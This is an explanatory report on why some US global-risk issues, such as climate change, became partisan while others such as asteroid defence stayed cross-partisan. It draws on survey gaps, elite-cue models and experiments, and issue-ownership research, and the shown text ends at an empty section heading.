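# Why some global risks became partisan issues and others did not

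## What it means for a risk to become partisan

A global risk is a danger that could do serious harm across much of the world, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or a large asteroid impact. Any of these would hurt both Democrats and Republicans, but party affiliation predicts Americans' views on some global risks well and on others poorly.

An issue is cross-partisan when substantial parts of both parties, including voters and officeholders, support it or oppose it. The opposite is partisan capture, in which one party champions the issue, the other defines itself against it, and party identity predicts what people believe and how they vote on it. There is no agreed threshold for capture, and an issue can move towards it over many years.

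Ozone depletion happens when industrial chemicals thin a layer of the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Politicians of both US parties backed phasing out those chemicals in the 1980s, and concern about the problem has stayed largely cross-partisan. Asteroid defence means finding objects on course for Earth and pushing them aside. Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* describes strong support for it from both parties, in Congress and among voters, whichever party was in control.

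Democrats and Republicans held fairly similar views of climate change in the late 1990s, but Gallup's *Partisan Gaps Expand Most on Government Power, Climate* (2023) places it among the issues that now divide them most. Pandemic preparedness covers the stockpiles, disease surveillance and vaccine research that a government pays for before an outbreak. It began with support from both parties and little public attention, but has become more partisan. Nuclear arms control means agreements that limit or cut nuclear weapons. Presidents of both parties signed such treaties, but support for them has since come to depend more on party.

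### One survey question, two dangers

The usual measure of division among voters is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of each party's supporters who give the same answer to a survey question. *Americans' Views of Space* (Kennedy and Tyson, 2023), a Pew Research Center report, describes two gaps that are unusually easy to compare. In May and June 2023, 10,329 US adults rated nine priorities for NASA. They could call each one a top priority, an important but lower priority, not too important, or something NASA should not do.

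In a Pew survey, 64% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans said monitoring asteroids that could hit the Earth should be a top priority for NASA, a gap of 7 points. For monitoring key parts of the Earth's climate system, the figures were 69% and 30%, a gap of 39 points. Both groups include independents who lean towards the party. The two items were part of the same question, and Pew shuffled the order of the items.

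This comparison rules out a general Republican dislike of NASA as the explanation for the climate gap, because that would have made the asteroid gap large too. In a 2022 Pew survey, 71% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats viewed the agency favourably, and Edwards-Levy, in *Would you go to the moon?* for CNN, also finds opinion of the space programme relatively unpolarised. The price of cutting emissions doesn't directly explain the gap either, because the question was only about monitoring. None of the other eight items had a gap above 12 points. Something about the subject of climate was enough to divide the parties, even when the task was to collect data.

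These figures need some care because "top priority" is a demanding answer. Only a quarter of Republicans thought climate monitoring was unimportant or that NASA shouldn't do it, so most of those who didn't call it a top priority still called it important. The wording of the question matters too. When Ipsos (2026) asked in April 2026 about "monitoring the earth's climate, weather and natural disasters", 90% of adults called it important and 8% did not. Ipsos published no split by party for that item. But Republicans and Republican leaners make up a little under half of adults, so even if the entire 8% came from that group, they would be about 17% of it, compared with a quarter in Pew's survey. This comparison is only suggestive, since the polls used different answer scales and were three years apart, but some people who dislike the word "climate" may still support monitoring hurricanes.

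A partisan gap also doesn't show whether support is rising or falling. Pew had asked the same question five years earlier, and Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans Believe It Is Essential…* (2018) reports that 63% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans gave asteroid monitoring the top rating, while 78% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans gave it to climate monitoring. Both gaps grew by 5 points between the two surveys. The climate gap widened because the share giving climate monitoring the top rating fell in both parties, and fell more among Republicans.

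### Belief, priority and remedy

People can be divided on climate change in at least three ways. They may disagree about whether the risk is real, including what causes it. They may agree that it is real but disagree about how much priority it deserves, or share the worry but disagree about a particular remedy. The partisan gaps on these questions can differ widely within a single issue, as two sets of surveys show. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) draws on Pew surveys from March and April 2026. *Partisan Views* (2024), from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, provides the earlier set.

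| What the question was about | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity | 75% | 21% | 54 | Kennedy and Pula |
| Priority: climate change is a very big problem for the country | 63% | 14% | 49 | Kennedy and Pula |
| Remedy: the US should take part in international efforts | 92% | 54% | 38 | Kennedy and Pula |
| Remedy: government should encourage the making of electric cars | 70% | 16% | 54 | Resources for the Future |
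| Remedy: tax breaks for power companies that cut pollution from coal | 62% | 57% | 5 | Resources for the Future |

Of the three, belief is the most sensitive to question wording, even though it concerns a matter of fact. Resources for the Future asked whether human action was at least partly responsible for any warming, and 92% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans agreed, a gap of 25 points. Pew's question, which uses the word "mostly", gives a gap of 54 points. Gallup made people choose between human activity and natural change, and *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup* (2026), from the National Center for Science Education, reports that 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans chose human activity, a gap of 62 points. Many Republicans evidently think that people and nature both contribute, and the size of the gap depends on how a pollster's answer options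 classify them. The three figures are not strictly comparable, because Gallup and Resources for the Future report independents separately, while Pew counts those who lean toward a party with that party. The gap from a single poll is therefore weak evidence of how divided an issue is, and a series of gaps on the same question is much better evidence.

Priority is easy to confuse with salience, which is how much attention the public and the news give an issue. When pollsters ask about one problem at a time, many people rate it a high priority. In April 2026, 49% of registered voters wanted the president and Congress to give global warming high or very high priority, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University. But in Echelon Insights' *February 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), only 5% of voters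 named the environment and climate change as the biggest or second-biggest issue facing the country, against 41% for the cost of living. Asteroid monitoring shows the difference more clearly, since six in ten Americans call it a top priority for NASA when asked, but hardly anyone brings it up otherwise.

The partisan gap varies most from one remedy to another. Yale and George Mason researchers split each party by ideology, which shows a starker contrast than comparing whole parties would. They found that 84% of liberal Democrats and 11% of conservative Republicans gave global warming high priority. Yet 95% of liberal Democrats and 85% of conservative Republicans supported federal money to help farmers store more carbon in their soil. For a full transition to clean energy by 2050, support was 93% and 31%. Resources for the Future tested 22 policies and found that majorities of both parties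 favoured seven and opposed two, while the parties' majorities disagreed on the other thirteen. So a party's voters can reject a cause by name and still accept a fair number of the policies its advocates want.

### Voters and officeholders

Division among officeholders is measured separately, usually with roll-call votes, which record how each member of the House or Senate voted. The share of Democrats voting yes minus the share of Republicans voting yes gives a figure much like the partisan gap in a survey. This measure has a big advantage over surveys because votes, unlike answers to a pollster, have consequences.

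Roll calls mislead in other ways. Party leaders choose most of the bills that reach the floor, so a question that splits their own members may never come to a vote. Congress passes many uncontroversial measures by voice vote or unanimous consent, which don't record how each member voted, so roll calls overrepresent conflict. A member who votes against a large spending bill may not object to the asteroid telescope it would fund.

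Researchers also estimate a whole party's position on an issue by asking voters or experts where it stands, or by coding its election manifestos and campaign statements. The handbook chapter *Party strategies* (Magyar, Wagner and Zur, 2023) cites research finding that these methods agree closely on where parties stand at a given moment, but not on how far parties have moved. Claims that an issue became partisan are claims about movement, so they warrant more caution than claims about where the parties are today.

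A party's voters and officeholders can disagree about a risk. As the table shows, 54% of Republicans in March 2026 supported American participation in international efforts on climate change, but by then the Trump administration had taken the country out of international climate agreements. It had also weakened limits on power-plant emissions, although 61% of Republicans in the 2024 Resources for the Future survey wanted government to reduce those emissions.

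One explanation is that Republican officials oppose climate policy more than their voters do, and can do so without losing much support because few of those voters care strongly about the issue. In the same 2024 survey, global warming was extremely important to 37% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans. Another is that "international efforts" is a vague and appealing phrase, and some people who endorse it were also glad to leave the actual agreements. Both explanations are probably true to some extent.

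The same asymmetry complicates the word "capture", which requires one party to define itself against the issue, not just be indifferent to it. Even among conservative Republicans, 45% told the Yale and George Mason survey that a candidate's stance on global warming made no difference to them, while 36% preferred a candidate who opposes action and 18% one who supports it. Climate change is the clearest case of capture among the five, but capture is still lopsided among voters.

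### Valence issues and position issues

An older distinction in political science, between valence and position issues, helps explain why division on these risks is puzzling. In the 1950s, the economist Anthony Downs described elections as a contest along a line from left to right, in which each voter picks the nearest party. In *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963), the political scientist Donald Stokes objected that competition between American parties is very unlike a contest along a single line, and that many issues don't have opposing sides to choose between. He called these valence issues: nearly everyone wants the same outcome, and the parties compete over who can deliver it. On a position issue, parties or voters want opposing outcomes or policies. Stokes counted the prohibition of alcohol and civil liberties among the position issues.

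Magyar and colleagues use the economy as their example. Everybody prefers a strong economy to a weak one, so the state of the economy is a valence issue, but whether to strengthen it by raising taxes and benefits or by cutting them is a position issue. De Sio (2010), in *Beyond "position" and "valence"*, puts both kinds of issue on one scale, according to how much people agree.

By this standard all five risks start out as valence issues, since no party campaigns for asteroid impacts or pandemics. A politician gains nothing by opposing the goal of preventing them, and can only claim to be better at reaching it or change the subject. Parties can therefore disagree only about the means, as they do on the economy, or about the facts. Climate change is unusual in that they disagree about both. A voter who doubts that people are warming the planet doesn't want a hotter one, but sees only the costs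 of the remedy. The parties then have no shared goal to compete over for that voter's support, and opposing action can win votes.

A position issue can divide the country without being partisan. If each party contains many people on both sides, the issue is still cross-partisan in the sense used here. It is captured only if the split runs along party lines.

### Why the evidence is mostly American

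This report focuses on the United States partly because it has recorded votes in Congress and long-running surveys that separate respondents by party. Having two large parties also makes the partisan gap simple to define. The country also has more influence than most on how global risks are handled. NASA leads the world's work on asteroid defence, and a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators who vote, so a united minority party can block one.

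This simple picture does not apply to systems with more than two parties. Magyar and colleagues explain that in the standard models two parties tend to converge on the voter in the middle, while with three or more no arrangement is stable, because a party squeezed between two rivals gains by moving past one of them. Small parties also have reason to stress extreme positions and neglected issues. In such a system, a small party might take up a risk without the larger ones opposing it, and the American pattern of one party for and one against would never form. *US voters linking climate crisis to rising bills despite Trump's 'green scam' claims*, a news article on e-mc2.gr, describes the United States as highly polarised on climate, unlike most other industrialised countries. This fits the theory, but a journalist's summary is weak evidence for a comparison between countries.

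The two American parties were moving apart on many issues at once, which makes it hard to tell why any one risk became partisan. Gallup compared 24 issues between 2003 and 2023 and found that every partisan gap had either stayed roughly the same or widened. Gallup chose prominent issues, so the pattern may be weaker for obscure ones. Still, a wider gap on pandemics or arms control could reflect the general trend more than anything particular to that risk. Party sorting, in which people's views and party come into line, makes the cause even harder to identify. People may adopt their party's view or leave a party whose view they dislike, and a series of polls that samples different people each time can't show which happened.

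## How signals from politicians shape public opinion

Most people have not studied atmospheric chemistry or read an arms treaty, so their views on global risks depend heavily on what others tell them. Politicians are among the people they hear from most. An elite cue is a public signal from a politician or other prominent figure, such as a speech, vote or endorsement, that shows people which side their group is on. If voters mostly follow these cues, a partisan gap opens when party leaders take opposite sides, and views on a risk can stay similar across parties as long as leaders agree about it or say nothing.

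### Receiving, accepting and sampling

John Zaller, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, built the best-known model of this process in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). His Receive-Accept-Sample model, named for its three steps, describes how people take in "considerations" and use them to answer pollsters' questions. A consideration is any reason that might tip a person towards one side of a political issue.

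To receive a message, a person has to come across it and understand it. The more attention people pay to an issue, the more of the messages about it they receive.

People then accept or resist each message they receive. *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Magazinnik, reproduces Zaller's rule that people resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. For example, a Republican who follows politics discounts a proposal because they know it comes from leading Democrats, while one who doesn't may think it sounds sensible and accept it. Poorly informed people therefore accept most of the messages they receive, but they receive few.

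When a pollster asks a question, people sample whatever considerations come to mind and average over them. Recent ones come to mind most easily. Zaller (1992), in *Basic processes of "attitude change"*, took this to mean that opinions change when new considerations shift the balance in people's heads, since people have no fixed attitudes for a campaign to replace.

The first two steps combine in a short formula, which Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, reproduces:

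Pr(change) = Pr(reception) × Pr(acceptance | reception)

The last term is the chance that a person accepts a message, given that he or she has received it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, though the chances of receiving a message follow an illustration by Zaller. A low-attention voter has a 0.1 chance of receiving a given message, and a high-attention voter has a 0.9 chance. No voter starts with an opinion about a new programme to guard against some global risk. Voters who accept only a favourable message support the programme, and those who accept only an unfavourable one oppose it. Voters who accept both or neither are equally likely to support or oppose it.

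If the leaders of both parties endorse the programme, no voter has a partisan reason to resist, so anyone who receives the message has a 0.8 chance of accepting it. Low-attention voters have a 0.1 chance of receiving it, so their chance of being persuaded is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. For high-attention voters, it is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The remaining voters split evenly for and against, so support is 54% in the low-attention group and 86% in the high-attention group, whatever their party.

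Now suppose that Democratic leaders endorse the programme and Republican leaders attack it equally loudly. High-attention voters recognise which party each message comes from. When they hear a message, they have a 0.8 chance of accepting it if it comes from their own party and a 0.2 chance if it comes from the other. Low-attention voters mostly miss the party label, so their chances are 0.8 and 0.6. A high-attention Democrat then has a 0.72 chance of hearing and accepting the endorsement and a 0.18 chance of hearing and accepting the attack. For a low-attention Democrat, the chances are 0.08 and 0.06. Support in each Democratic group is 50% plus half the difference between the two chances, and support in the matching Republican group is 50% minus the same amount.

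| Support for the programme (invented numbers) | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders agree, low-attention voters | 54% | 54% | 0 |
| Leaders agree, high-attention voters | 86% | 86% | 0 |
| Leaders split, low-attention voters | 51% | 49% | 2 |
| Leaders split, high-attention voters | 77% | 23% | 54 |

The best-informed people divide most because they hear more of the argument and are better at telling which side each part of it came from. In this example, the gap equals the chance of hearing a message multiplied by the difference between the two chances of accepting it, which is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for high-attention voters and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for low-attention voters.

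Under this formula, a message from the other party can win the most converts among moderately attentive voters. If they have a 0.5 chance of receiving the message and a 0.5 chance of accepting it, their chance of being converted is 0.25, compared with 0.18 for the most attentive voters and 0.06 for the least attentive.

### How well the model fits

When no prominent figure opposes a political message, it can move people who follow politics closely more than the general public. In August 1971, for example, Richard Nixon announced wage and price controls, a sharp break with his own policy, and commentators across the political spectrum praised the decision. Zaller (1992), in *The mainstream and polarization effects*, reports that in a survey of political activists under way at the time, support for controls among Republicans rose from 37% to 82% almost overnight, while most Democrats had already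 favoured controls. Among the general public, support rose by only about 10 points in the following weeks.

*What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) used a 2008 internet survey of registered voters, which included a test of political knowledge, to study opinion on issues that divided political leaders. On issue after issue, including government action on global warming, Democrats and Republicans were furthest apart among the voters who scored highest. These voters' opinions on different issues were also linked. Among the best-informed quarter, 63% of those who wanted to pull out of Iraq favoured government action on warming, compared with 11% of those who wanted to stay. The two issues seem to have little in common except that the same politicians took positions on both.

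Two of Zaller's cases count against the idea that well-informed people have simply thought harder and reached the conclusions that suit their values. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the federal budget deficit an important problem in 2007, under George W. Bush, but less likely to in 2011, under Barack Obama. The differences and the reversal were largest among the best informed, and it is unlikely that so many people's values changed in four years. In the second case, highly informed liberals turned against the Vietnam War between 1964 and 1966 as some prominent figures began to criticise it, while moderately informed liberals became more supportive because they were still hearing mostly the louder pro-war message. Steady reasoning from liberal values would not have moved the two groups in opposite directions.

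Other tests supported the model less well. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, studied Canada's 1988 election, which turned on a free-trade agreement with the United States, using interviews with about 80 voters on each of the campaign's 47 days. As Zaller would expect, attentive voters were much more likely to know where the parties stood on ties with the United States (65% of the most aware third did, compared with 30% of the least aware). But among voters who knew the parties' positions, the most aware were no more likely than others to bring their view of the agreement into line with their general leanings. Zaller did allow that attention matters less when a message is loud and familiar, since everyone then hears it and recognises its source. Dobrzynska and Blais objected that this makes the model too easy to defend after the fact. The objection is fair, but most global risks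 get far less coverage than that agreement did, so attention should matter more for them.

Enns argued that public opinion responds to the proportion of liberal and conservative messages people receive, rather than the number. If the news contains 20 liberal messages and 10 conservative ones, a voter who receives nine-tenths of them gets 18 and 9, and a voter who receives a tenth gets 2 and 1. For both, two-thirds of the messages are liberal. Enns found that more and less educated Americans changed their views on Vietnam and defence spending at the same time and in the same direction. But each of those groups includes supporters of both parties, so its average can hide a partisan split. In the worked example with divided leaders, high- and low-attention voters both average 50% support, which would hide a 54-point partisan gap. Enns's evidence is most persuasive about events such as rising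 casualties, which every news source reports.

### Experiments with party labels

An experimenter can learn what people would have thought without a cue, which surveys can't show, by presenting the same policy to randomly chosen groups and changing only who supports it.

In 2003, the social psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested how party endorsements affect views on welfare policy. In his paper *Party Over Policy*, students with strong party loyalties read what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare plan. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and provided food stamps, housing help, full medical insurance and college tuition. The strict version paid $250 a month for at most a year and a half, with few extras. Both were more extreme than almost all real programmes. Some students also read that 95% of one party's members in the House of Representatives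 supported the plan, compared with 10% of the other's.

The first experiment used 72 students. Liberals rated a plan 5.46 on a 7-point scale of support if Democrats backed it and 3.15 if Republicans did, and conservatives gave 5.49 to Republican-backed plans and 2.69 to Democratic ones. Whether the plan was generous or strict made no difference to how liberals and conservatives divided over it. Two further experiments, one with liberals and one with conservatives, added a condition with no party information:

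| Average support, from 1 to 7 | Generous plan | Strict plan |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, no party information | 4.75 | 3.31 |
| Liberals, told that Republicans back the generous plan or Democrats the strict one | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Conservatives, no party information | 3.00 | 4.71 |
| Conservatives, told that Republicans back the generous plan and Democrats the strict one | 5.00 | 3.57 |

Without party labels, the students could tell the plans apart and had the preferences one would expect. Those preferences changed when they learned which party backed each plan. Conservatives who saw the labels reported reading as closely as those who didn't, and they remembered as many details. In the first experiment, participants rated the influence of the plan's details on their opinion at 5.71 out of 7, and that of typical Democrats' or Republicans' views at 3.25.

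Cohen's results are striking, but they come from small groups of students whom he selected for their partisanship and told that each party was nearly unanimous. He also changed both parties' positions at once, so a liberal who rejected a Republican plan might have been following Democrats or reacting against Republicans.

In *Polarizing Cues*, Nicholson (2012) tried to separate how a politician's endorsement affects his own party from how it affects the other party, using the 2008 presidential election. Barack Obama and John McCain held the same position on immigration and on housing foreclosures, so Nicholson could truthfully name either as a supporter. One group read only the policy, another read that Obama backed it, and a third read that McCain did. In a 2014 summary for the American Journal of Political Science, Nicholson wrote that neither candidate's endorsement raised support in his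 own party, but each lowered it in the other. An elite cue from the party a person opposes is called an out-party cue, and it can push that person toward the opposite position.

If Nicholson is right that out-party cues are stronger, a politician who champions a risk gains little among supporters and loses opponents who might otherwise have agreed. But the evidence is mixed. The conference paper *Affect or Ideology* reports that cues from people's own party do increase their support, and that how warmly people feel about the parties matters more to the strength of their reaction than any other factor measured. Nicholson's null result for in-party cues may also reflect the timing, since many supporters have probably guessed where their candidate stands by late in a campaign.

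Donald Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements on a range of issues, so Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could attribute either kind of policy to him without inventing anything. Strong Republicans, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to adopt his position, whether it was liberal or conservative.

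That last finding seems to contradict Zaller's claim that the best-informed people respond most to cues from their own side. Cohen found no difference by knowledge. Part of the explanation is that experiments give the cue to everyone, including people who pay little attention to politics. Outside the laboratory, the people most willing to follow a leader may be the least likely to hear what the leader said.

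### Cues about climate change

Phillip Ehret, Leaf Van Boven and David Sherman tested how party cues affected support for a real proposal, a carbon tax on the ballot in Washington State in 2016. The tax had supporters and opponents on both the left and the right, so the researchers could show people different selections of genuine endorsements. *Elite influence on public attitudes about climate policy* (Van Boven and Sherman, 2021) reports that Democrats supported the tax more than Republicans did in every condition. The gap was wider among people who saw Democrats in favour and Republicans against than among people who saw the reverse. Unlike in Cohen's first experiment, the policy's content still had some influence, possibly because people already associated carbon taxes with the left. Cues had more effect on people who knew more about climate policy.

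Van Boven and Sherman think that cues work mainly by telling people what others in their party believe. Participants overestimated how strongly ordinary Democrats and Republicans would oppose each other's policies. Once the researchers controlled for these estimates, the endorsements no longer had a significant effect. They acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational, because they did not manipulate the estimates separately.

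Cues from politicians can also narrow partisan gaps in opinion. Van Boven and Sherman describe an Australian experiment in which Green and conservative voters moved closer together on an emissions trading plan after learning that leaders of both major parties supported it. The same voters moved apart on renewable energy targets when they learned that conservative leaders wanted to cut them.

Experiments can show that cues affect opinion, but not whether they produced the actual division over climate change. Merkley and Stecula (2020) studied that division in *Party Cues in the News* by combining nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, meaning doubt about the science of climate change. The measure is annual from 1986 to 2014, and quarterly from 2001. They then used software to code news coverage for possible causes, including messages from each party's politicians, and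 checked which of these moved with scepticism. Cues from party leaders did, Democratic cues most of all, even when the measure covered only Republicans' scepticism. They concluded that Republicans had reacted against Democrats who were urging action. To test whether such cues could cause scepticism, they also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

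This study is the best evidence that out-party cues helped to divide Americans on a global risk. It suggests that an issue could become partisan without any campaign by the other party, simply because its best-known advocates all belong to one side. However, Democratic politicians speak most about climate when a bill or treaty is under debate, which is also when its opponents are busiest, so a link in the time series may partly reflect the opponents' work. The experiment's participants were Mechanical Turk workers, who aren't a representative sample of the country, and a short experiment can't reproduce years of news.

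Scientists accept both human-caused warming and evolution, but many Americans doubt one or the other. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (2018), Michael Tesler argued that politicians and other prominent figures drive the doubts about climate but not the doubts about evolution. This fits Zaller's model, since many people learn a religious account of human origins in childhood and can form a view of evolution without politicians' guidance, while hardly anyone grows up with a view on carbon dioxide.

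### When arguments compete with cues

Research since these experiments suggests that voters do consider the substance of policies. According to *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues*, the political scientist John Bullock found in 2011 that when people read extensive descriptions of a policy, the information affected their preferences more than party cues did.

In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand showed Americans arguments for positions on 24 policy issues, and told them that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leaders' cues often moved people more than the arguments did, but the arguments had as much effect with a contrary cue as without one. For example, if an argument raises support by 4 points and a leader's opposition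 lowers it by 7, support among people who encounter both falls by 3 points, instead of the 7 it would have fallen without the argument.

Coppock (2016) reached a compatible conclusion from 20 survey experiments. People's views moved slightly in the direction of the information they saw, regardless of their ideology, and in most cases the change lasted at least ten days. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby) found that reading one opinion article shifted views on its subject by about half a point on a 7-point scale for at least a month, with little difference between supporters of different parties.

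The most recent experiments help to explain why party cues dominate in some studies and barely matter in others. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested the old idea that people rely on party cues when they lack the facts or the will to think. In two large experiments on American adults, they gave some participants details of the policies and got others to think harder. The details weakened the influence of party cues, but the extra thinking did not. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) adds that the effect of the details varied by issue, and that some participants may have read them for hints about what people like them were supposed to think.

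Cohen's students also had detailed descriptions, but they followed their party anyway. The results probably differ because he studied committed partisans and showed them parties that disagreed almost completely. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) found that when people see the parties as polarised, endorsements influence them more and substantive information influences them less. Facts about a risk are therefore less able to bring voters back together once leaders have split over it.

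People also resist party cues on issues they care about. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* reports a survey that interviewed the same people twice. Party cues were less likely to change people's views on issues they had already called important, especially when the cue went against their party's usual position. Hardly any Americans name climate change as the country's biggest problem, and fewer still would name asteroids or arms treaties, so party leaders have plenty of room to influence opinion on global risks.

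### Do leaders lead or follow?

The discussion so far assumes that voters adopt the positions politicians choose, but politicians also adopt positions they think voters already hold. The strongest evidence that politicians lead voters comes from Gabriel Lenz's book *Follow the Leader?* (2012). According to Zaller, Lenz showed that presidents and presidential candidates can bring ordinary supporters round to their positions on major issues, but that these supporters gave their new opinions little weight when they voted. Lenz examined only a few cases over short periods, so voters may give such opinions more weight with time. If they don't, voters could be sharply divided by party on a global risk and still not punish their own party's politicians for departing from its position.

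Vietnam was Zaller's main example of politicians leading public opinion, but it is also the best example of them following it. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson both doubted that the United States could succeed there, but they expected that if South Vietnam fell to communism, Republicans would attack them for it and voters would side with the Republicans. Polls at the time didn't show such a deep commitment to Vietnam. The presidents were responding to latent opinion, the views they expected people to hold by the next election, after the other party had made its case. Congress then authorised force, with only two senators and no member of the House voting against it. Attentive voters saw their leaders agree and supported the war, but the leaders agreed partly because they feared how voters would react if South Vietnam fell.

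Polling evidence on cues is hard to interpret because politicians may choose positions that their supporters are ready to accept. Cues and opinions will then move together even when the cues have little effect. Zaller came to think that his 1992 book had overstated the influence of cues for this reason. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who sees which cue, but they can't show why a politician would send it.

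Some voters change their party instead of their opinion. In research cited by Zaller, Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels used a survey that followed the same people from 1982 to 1997, while the parties moved apart on abortion. Among the best informed, the correlation between party and abortion views rose from 0.04 to 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Achen and Bartels concluded that women, who on average cared more about abortion, tended to change parties, while men were more likely to change their views. Thomas Carsey and Geoffrey Layman, also using repeated interviews, found that well-informed people who didn't care much about abortion adjusted their opinion to their party. Among those who did care, some changed their opinion and some changed party.

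Few people seem likely to leave a party over a global risk such as an asteroid impact, so leaders have more freedom on these issues than on abortion or war. This makes the leaders' own reasons for taking sides more important. In 1992, Zaller described scientifically minded experts as the source of new party positions, but he abandoned that view twenty years later. By then he thought that new positions on abortion had come from feminists and religious conservatives who fought for influence over the parties' nominations, and that the parties had then passed these positions down to their voters.

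## How an issue comes to belong to one party

When politicians start talking about a new danger, voters already have an idea of what each party cares about. For decades, Americans have trusted Democrats more on education, health care and the environment, and Republicans more on taxes, crime and national security. Political scientists call this issue ownership, the public's lasting belief that one party cares more about a problem or handles it better. Ownership affects which party takes up a risk and what the other party can gain by responding, but it doesn't by itself divide people over the risk.

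### Reputation as a campaign asset

The British scholars Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie introduced the term "issue ownership" in 1983. Researchers studying campaign platforms had noticed that parties seldom argued directly for opposite policies. Instead, each party talked about the subjects on which it had a good reputation and played down the rest. As van der Brug (2017) explains in *Issue Ownership*, Budge and Farlie assumed that most politicians in a given period favour much the same response to a problem, so parties mainly compete over which problems get attention. Budge and Farlie could predict election results quite well from the themes that dominated the news.

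Petrocik (1996) applied the idea to American presidential elections in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*. He expected candidates to stress the issues on which voters rated them above their opponents. A campaign could then win votes by changing which problem people had in mind, without changing anyone's view of any policy. He analysed news reports, voters' answers about which problems mattered most, and the vote in elections from 1960 to 1992. Candidates did stress different problems, and election results varied with the problems that worried voters. Those worries also influenced individual votes after he allowed for the usual predictors of voting.

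A party's advantage on an issue can be temporary. Green and Jennings quote Petrocik's distinction between long-term ownership, which comes from a party's constituency, and a short-term "lease" on a performance issue. In a later article, *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000*, Petrocik (2003) counted the economy, officials' conduct and national security among the issues that neither party automatically owns. If the economy shrinks under one party, the other has an advantage until conditions change. If a government handles an outbreak badly, the other party might gain a similar advantage.

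Later research only partly supports the prediction about campaigns. Candidates often talk about the same subjects because they can't ignore what worries voters. In 2015 Budge himself wrote that it might be better to say that parties "cannot disown" their issues than that they own them. A party may therefore be able to neglect a global risk only while voters aren't worried about it.

### What owners do with their issues

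Pollsters usually identify an issue's owner by asking which party would handle it better, but this doesn't show why people choose that party. In *Partisan Priorities* (2013), Patrick Egan used thousands of such questions from forty years of polls to test three explanations: voters like the owner's policies, the owner gets better results, or the owner gives the issue higher priority.

Egan found no sign that the party that owns an issue has more popular policies on it. The typical voter was more likely to agree with Republicans on jobs and with Democrats on foreign policy, the reverse of what ownership would suggest. Egan also found no detectable improvement in objective measures of national conditions on a party's owned issues when it held power, and most Americans paid too little attention to those measures to assign credit correctly.

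The evidence supported the explanation that parties own issues because they prioritise them. Partisans, from party leaders to ordinary voters, ranked their own party's issues above others, and each party passed major laws and spent money on its issues when in office. Voters who say that a party can "handle" an issue are mostly recognising that effort.

Egan also found that parties respond less to shifts in public opinion on the issues they own, because their activists are especially rigid on those issues. His main example is taxes. In April 2012, a CNN survey found that 72% of Americans wanted people earning $1 million or more to pay at least 30% of their income in tax. The budget House Republicans had passed the month before would have cut the top rate from 35% to 25%. All but six of the 242 House Republicans had signed a pledge, written by the lobbying group Americans for Tax Reform, to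 oppose increases in income tax rates. Senator Richard Lugar, who had not signed, lost his primary that May to a challenger who had.

*Issue Ownership and Representation* suggests other possible reasons for this unresponsiveness, including that voters who are uncertain about a policy may trust the party that owns the issue because they think it shares their preferences. Whatever the reason, the party that voters trust most to deal with a danger may have unusual freedom to propose remedies that most of them don't want.

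### Doubts about ownership

The usual survey question has a serious flaw because people who like a party tend to say it would handle almost any problem better. Van der Brug also cites British, Danish and American studies in which voters rated a party as more competent when they agreed with its policies. In 20 long interviews about how people answer the question, many interviewees mentioned agreeing with a party's policies. The theory was meant as an alternative to Downs's, in which voters choose the party whose policies are nearest their own views, but the survey question partly measures that nearness.

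Van der Brug proposes asking which party cares most about an issue, rather than which is most competent to handle it. Even people who detest an anti-immigration party can agree that immigration matters to it. This fits Egan's finding about priorities. It also means that ownership implies less about voters' support, since they may see a party as committed to a problem and still dislike its solution.

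*Three Concepts of Issue Competence* ranks each party's issues against one another instead of comparing the parties, using 10,920 survey items from five countries. Late in 2007, Republicans and Democrats gave George W. Bush very different marks, but both rated him highest on homeland security out of seven issues, with education, taxes and the economy in the next three places. Liking a party therefore affects the overall mark much more than the order of the issues. The comparison covers only a few months, and it is indirect evidence about parties because the question was about a president.

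The same rankings show that a party's reputation on an issue can change a lot. Running the government was the Republicans' best issue in 1976–1980 and their eleventh best in 2008–2012. The Democrats' best issue was welfare and housing through the 1980s and the environment in the 1990s. When one party lost ground on an issue, the other rarely gained. Egan, however, found that most issues had the same owner in the 1970s as four decades later. The two results are compatible, because a party can lose ground on an issue and still be ahead of its rival.

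### From ownership to opposition

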